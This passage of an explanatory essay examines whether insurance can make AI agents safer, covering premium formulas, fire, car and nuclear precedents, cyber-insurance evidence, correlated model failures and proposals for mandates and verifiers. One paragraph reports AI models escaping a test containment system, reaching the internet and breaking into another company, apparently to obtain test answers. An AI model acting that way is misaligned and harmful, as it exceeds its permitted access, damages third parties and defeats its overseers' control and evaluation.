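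The bank then limits the size of the payments its agent can make, and new tests put the average mistake at $3,000. The expected loss falls to $60,000 and the premium to $112,500. If the limit cost $30,000 to build, it pays for itself in about five months. The system term covers safeguards whose effect is hard to measure. For example, the insurer might apply a factor of 0.9 if an employee approves unusual payments, which would cut the premium by another $11,250. An insurer shouldn't put the same safeguard into both terms, because that would count its benefit twice.

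This is schedule rating with a better estimate of the basic rate, and it would give the bank the same kind of incentive that a warehouse owner had to install fire doors. The weak point is the estimate, because if the agent makes mistakes three times as often with real customers as in the tests, the bank loses $180,000 a year, well over the $112,500 premium. UL's engineers could heat a door roughly as a fire would, but someone testing an agent has to guess what customers will ask and what attackers will try, and the attackers can change their methods after the test.

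Trout and colleagues have some evidence that agents are becoming easier to insure. AIUC built indexes of AI incidents and AI usage from public databases, company disclosures, court cases and similar sources. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive, and an insurer can lose money even with fewer incidents if a few are very large.

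The proposal keeps the largest losses out of ordinary policies. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty model could cause claims from thousands of policyholders. Insurers would, for now, exclude losses that originate in the underlying model, and would leave catastrophes above about $50 billion mainly to special pools and governments. The formula is therefore meant for the many companies that build or use agents, and would do much less to discipline the few that make the models.

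### The precedents from fire and cars

Trout and colleagues use UL to show how a private standard can turn into law. Their best example is the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects the kind of sparking that damaged wires produce. UL investigated the devices in 1995 and introduced a standard in late 1996, and the National Electrical Code required them in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The interrupters probably account for some of the drop, though wiring and appliances also changed over those 23 years. Insurers had stopped paying for UL some eighty years before it introduced the standard, so the example is better evidence that safety standards work than that insurers can produce them.

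The interrupters went from investigation to code requirement in four years, which is fast for a building rule. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it would double twelve times in that period. The paper concedes that standards for AI agents will have to change far faster than electrical ones. AIUC-1 is revised quarterly to try to keep up, whereas ISO 42001 will probably change about every five years. But a standard that changes every quarter is hard to write into law. Around 1918, a city usually took at least two years to pass a building code. The paper also warns that legislators could lock in a bad or outdated standard.

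City grading is the paper's model for judging a whole organisation. The modern descendant of the National Board's schedule scores a community's fire defences from 0 to 105.5, and insurers charge less where the score is better. The paper describes a possible score for agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring and test results and on how well the company manages them. It says the discounts exist because the schedules work, and cites an estimate that adopting updated building codes brings $11 of benefits for every $1 of cost. That estimate covers the benefits of the codes but doesn't show whether grading persuaded any city to adopt them, which is what insurers would want credit for.

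Proponents cite car safety as a precedent in which insurers acted before the federal government. Auto insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and it later published ratings of how well cars protect people in crashes. Manufacturers redesigned their cars to score better, regulators could then raise the legal minimum, and the institute made its tests harder. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and proponents attribute much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted. This is stronger evidence of the institute's influence than the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, which they also cite, because the institute didn't exist for more than half of that century. The ratings also reached car buyers directly, so they could work even if no insurer changed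 its prices.

A medical example is closer to what they want for AI, because insurers shared their data and rewarded the people who acted on it. Malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, and insurers and American anaesthesiologists later responded by pooling confidential claims to learn what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other improvements in medicine contributed.

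Trout and colleagues accept that insurers won't do this by default. Each insurer would like to keep its claims data to itself, and when competition is strong, an insurer that demands safeguards can lose customers to one that doesn't. Fire insurers dealt with this through local boards that agreed on prices, which antitrust law now makes much harder. Trout and colleagues instead want regulators, industry bodies and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) to press for minimum standards. A reinsurer could refuse to back an insurer that covers AI agents without checking them. This might work because most insurers need reinsurance, but reinsurers compete for business too.

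The report estimates that good AI insurance would be worth roughly $200 billion to the United States over a decade. AIUC took an International Monetary Fund forecast of AI's effect on growth and changed one input, the country's score for AI readiness. The actual score is 0.77, and AIUC compared the results for 0.71 and 0.79. It chose those two scores itself, so the $200 billion mostly reflects how much it assumed insurance would matter.

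### Support from outside AIUC

Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case but gives government a larger role. In CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, he argues that insurers already regulate American AI, but mostly by excluding it from business policies. He wants them to offer conditional cover, and uses the NFPA's codes as his model. Private groups would draft the standards, and public bodies would reconcile them and give them legal force.

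Allen writes that state and local governments almost always adopt the model codes because insurers grade how well each community enforces them. This describes the present better than the early decades, when Woolson could think of only eight or nine cities that had adopted the National Board's building code. Allen's main point still holds, because Allen is asking for government adoption, the step that made fire codes apply to people without insurance.

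He also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers don't have to rely on what their customers tell them. The non-profit Fathom developed this idea, paid for Allen's research and employs someone who co-wrote the AIUC report. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also co-wrote that report, has objected that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, which is how the rating agencies went wrong. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers, that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they verify, and that insurers would still have their own money at risk. These safeguards would help, but a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed verifier.

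Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027. Taking part is voluntary, and companies whose systems pass can use the result as evidence in court. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

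## The case that the precedent does not transfer

AIUC's founders and Allen rely on what legal scholars call regulation by insurance, the idea that insurers' conditions, prices and inspections can reduce harm despite moral hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue argued for it in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), partly because insurers are often better than governments at collecting the information that safety rules depend on. In 2022 two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, argued that the idea was oversold.

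Sceptics start by arguing that an insurer's inspections may only undo the moral hazard that insurance creates. To reduce harm overall, the insurer has to make its customers more careful than they would have been without insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts this test but thinks insurers can pass it in the right conditions. Trout now works for AIUC, but finished the research before joining and without the company's funding.

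Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, have since applied the sceptical case to AI. Most of their evidence comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. Cyber insurers, like AI insurers, faced complicated software, scarce data and attackers who change their methods.

### Harm to people outside the contract

When a warehouse burned, its fire insurer owed the owner for the damage, so the insurer could reduce what it owed mainly by preventing fires or keeping them small. A liability insurer owes only what a court awards or the policyholder agrees to pay in a settlement, so it can also save money by making the policyholder harder to sue.

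Much of the harm from AI falls on people who have no contract with anyone involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their safeguards switched off. According to CSIS, the models found an unknown flaw in the system meant to contain them, got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked for $100 million worth of computing power to improve the wider community's defences, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide when CSIS published its report. Fires also spread to neighbours, but the neighbours often had their own fire insurance, so fire insurers as a group still paid for the damage.

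In cyber insurance, where lawsuits are a large part of the cost, insurers couldn't learn from their own claims which safeguards worked. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, and people whose data had leaked began to sue. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the people affected. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes insurers bringing in lawyers early so that plaintiffs could not obtain the investigators' findings. Some lawyers didn't even want a record of which safeguards the company had been using.

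Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees that this happens and adds that lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the breached company. Without those findings, the company may not know how the attackers got in and will have trouble preventing another breach.

Trout blames the law more than the insurers. Under a negligence rule, the victim must prove that the company took too little care, which courts usually judge by comparing the company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then save money by keeping its standards low. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so lawyers have much less to argue about and prevention becomes the better investment. Trout's main example is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, states made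 employers responsible for workplace injuries, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' safety engineers probably helped, but that period began years after the laws changed, and machinery was also improving.

Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that stricter liability also makes many customers pay twice to insure the same injury, once through their health insurance and again through prices that cover the company's liability insurance. To use invented numbers, if strict liability prevents $8 of injuries per customer each year but adds $12 to prices, each customer is safer but $4 worse off. This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday accidents, but a weaker one against Trout's proposal, which applies strict liability only to certain catastrophes.

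Some liability is necessary in any case. Insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their accidents if the law doesn't hold them liable, according to comments that the Institute for Law & AI (2025) published on California's draft report on frontier AI. The comments express their writers' views, not the institute's.

Contracts can also separate the company that pays for a problem from the company that could fix it. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees from the previous twelve months, and other model developers offer similar terms, with an exception for copyright claims. If a customer pays $200,000 a year and a faulty model costs it $5 million, it can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The customer's insurer may cover the rest. That insurer can insist on better safeguards around the model but has no say over the model itself,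 whereas a warehouse owner could install the fire door its insurer wanted.

### Prices that ignore safety

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums, as fire insurers had rewarded sprinklers. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds that most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security paid about the same as before.

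Insurers had little to base a better price on. Companies kept most incidents secret, and attackers changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Insurers also relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A proper technical inspection would have found the gap, but inspections cost money and annoy customers, who can switch to a less demanding insurer. Ransomware claims rose unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

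Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as hard to price. Losses from AI have already ranged from the roughly 800 Canadian dollars Air Canada paid after its chatbot invented a refund policy to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An average of two losses that far apart is little use to an insurer setting a premium.

Trout replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that AI is unusually easy to test because an insurer can cheaply attack a working system and see how it fails. AIUC is attempting this with its tests and premium formula. Cyber insurers have also improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have settled on a few required safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. An insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the expected loss.

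Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none. If premiums rise with the scale of an AI company's operations, the company has some reason to expand more slowly. But such a premium gives it no reason to make each system safer, whereas schedule rating lowered an owner's premium for a specific improvement, such as a fire door.

The best evidence that insurers can price a fast-changing risk is the loss ratio of cyber insurers, the share of premiums paid out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40–60%. In 2017 the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the cyber insurance industry's loss ratio was only 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. Trout also found that, among the insurers that write the largest and most complicated policies, only those around the 95th percentile had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017, and even the worst rarely went much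 above 130%.

Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, when employees suddenly began working from home on poorly secured systems. That probably explains part of the rise, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019, before the pandemic.

None of these figures shows that insurance reduced harm. Suppose insurers collect $100 million in premiums and pay out $40 million, a loss ratio of 40%. If attacks, payouts and premiums all double, the ratio is still 40%, although the harm has doubled. Insurers can also keep the ratio down by excluding the worst attacks. And insurance doesn't cover most of the harm. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it pays for 28% of the losses in an insured company's average breach, and for between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. A better test would compare breaches at companies whose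 insurers required a safeguard with breaches at similar companies whose insurers didn't.

Insurance may even have made some attacks more profitable. *The Dark Side of Insurance* describes a cycle in which insurers pay ransoms, the ransoms fund more attacks, and the attacks increase demand for insurance.

Schwarcz and Wolff's finding about premiums doesn't prove that insurance had no effect on security. A company that switches on multi-factor authentication to get insured is safer even if its premium stays the same.

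Trout's best example of pricing without much data is nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious accident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one in 20,000 years. But reactors change slowly, so an insurer with a good estimate could use it for decades. Trout and colleagues estimate that it takes about 50 years to develop a nuclear plant, put it to use and learn from the experience, compared with about eight months for an AI agent.

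### When one model fails everywhere

Fire insurers eventually spread their policies over many cities so that one fire was less likely to ruin them. This doesn't work as well for AI, because companies in different cities and industries use the same few models.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year (again, these numbers are invented). If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about 100 claims in a typical year, or $100 million, and very rarely more than 130. Now suppose all the claims come from a single model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

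Insurers have responded mostly by preparing to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in 2025, and the one for general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages, according to CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

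Insurers with permission to exclude AI may not use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers expressly cover some AI losses and exclude others, while older policies that never mention AI may cover the rest by accident. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in this last group as of March 2026.

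Affirmative coverage, in which the insurer names the risk and charges for it, is still small. Specialist policies cover up to $25 million or $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the market will fill the gap, as it has for other new kinds of liability. Abraham also doubts that insurers make good regulators. The two positions are compatible, since insurance can become widely available without making anything safer. Cyber insurance, which also began with exclusions and low limits, took about 20 years to mature.

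Trout doesn't expect the market to cover AI catastrophes on its own, and proposes a narrow insurance mandate. It would apply only to the few companies that build the most advanced models, and only to specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each company would need about $2 billion or more of cover from a financially strong insurer. It could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to challenge its parent's decisions. Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that would require many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover and would allow exclusions. Under the broad mandate, insurers would exclude the catastrophes, and the largest AI companies would insure themselves.

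Today's insurers probably wouldn't sell the cover that the narrow mandate requires. Trout estimates from conversations with them that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of it, for 6–10% of the limit each year. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. Typical cyber policies cost between 0.05% and 0.5% of their limits. Trout expects too few insurers to offer cover much above $500 million.

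Trout would therefore like AI developers to form a mutual. They would share the cost of safety research, lend the mutual their engineers and keep the savings if losses fell, much as New England's mill owners did. If they refused, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more. But a mutual with few members can't spread its losses widely. Trout argues that with so much money at stake, the mutual would study the danger and monitor its members. That is plausible, though the members would also share an interest in rules that don't slow them down.

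After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear plant operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and share data on incidents, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for good performance. Serious incidents have since become less than a tenth as common. But the insurers were working alongside a strong federal regulator, so this record does not show that insurers could replace one.

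Nuclear power also has a government backstop, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If an accident costs more than the private insurance covers, the owners of every licensed reactor have to contribute. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes a similar rule for AI developers, which would give each of them a reason to care about its rivals' safety. The federal government also shares insured losses from terrorism up to $100 billion a year. It began doing so after the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion and many stopped covering terrorism.

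CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would suit AI without large changes. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, and an accident at one is obvious. A defect in an AI model might harm thousands of companies in different ways, and someone would have to prove that all the losses had the same cause. Insuring the developers directly, as Trout suggests, makes it easier to decide who needs cover, but someone would still have to prove the common cause.

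Weil also points out that an insurer that has promised $2 billion loses $2 billion whether the catastrophe costs $3 billion or $3 trillion, so its premium won't reflect the difference. Weil answers that many precautions prevent both small and large disasters. This seems right for containment failures like the one at OpenAI, but less likely for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, since an insurer focused on ordinary claims might never test for that.

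### What could replace rate agreements and city ordinances

An insurer that helps its customers prevent losses may not profit from it, because a rival that paid for none of the help can offer the safer customers a lower premium. Trout takes this point from Abraham and Schwarcz, and cites research showing that insurers with a monopoly invest more in prevention. Fire insurers reduced the problem by agreeing on rates.

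AI insurers have less room to coordinate than fire insurers had, and their antitrust exemption under the McCarran-Ferguson Act does not cover boycotts. Trout thinks a mutual of AI developers would be safe as long as it didn't arbitrarily refuse members. Trout and colleagues are more cautious about competing insurers, and describe antitrust law as an obstacle to their agreeing on policy wording or minimum safeguards. Pooling claims data is easier, since the law has exemptions for it that insurers don't always use. The major cyber insurers did not form a company to share data until 2021, after the ransomware surge had begun. Their experience suggests that insurers can cooperate without fixing prices, but may wait until they have lost a lot of money.

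Ordinances are harder to replace. A city could make every owner install fire doors, but Connecticut's verification pilot is voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail can stay out. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would come closer to an ordinance. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit them and report to federal officials.

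Weil's objection to letting developers choose and pay their verifiers also applies to this bill. Allen relies on state licensing to keep verifiers honest, but to tell when a verifier is too lenient, a government needs much of the expertise it hoped to get from the verifiers.

Manufacturers pay UL to test their products too. Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want impartial tests, whereas an AI system often endangers people who didn't buy it. This contrast is useful but overstated, because many households bought unlisted electric irons, and the insurers on UL's board probably did more than buyers to keep the tests impartial.

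Weil would replace the verifiers with insurers by requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, but a lenient insurer would have to pay the resulting claims. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil thinks it could do both without judging which models are safe. But the government would still have to decide how much cover is enough and which harms insurers may not exclude, and both decisions depend on how much damage AI could do.

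This incentive should work best for frequent losses. For rare disasters, an insurer can charge too little for years before anyone notices, as many did before the Chicago fire. Trout would deal with this by accepting only insurers with high financial ratings. Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports than wait for insurers to do so. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to demand. They praise a California law from September 2025 that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, even though it caps the penalty at $1 million for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

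Trout supports that law too. Reporting rules would help whichever side is right, because both insurers and regulators need to know what has gone wrong and which safeguards were in place. Fire insurers got much of their data through New York's 1911 reporting law.
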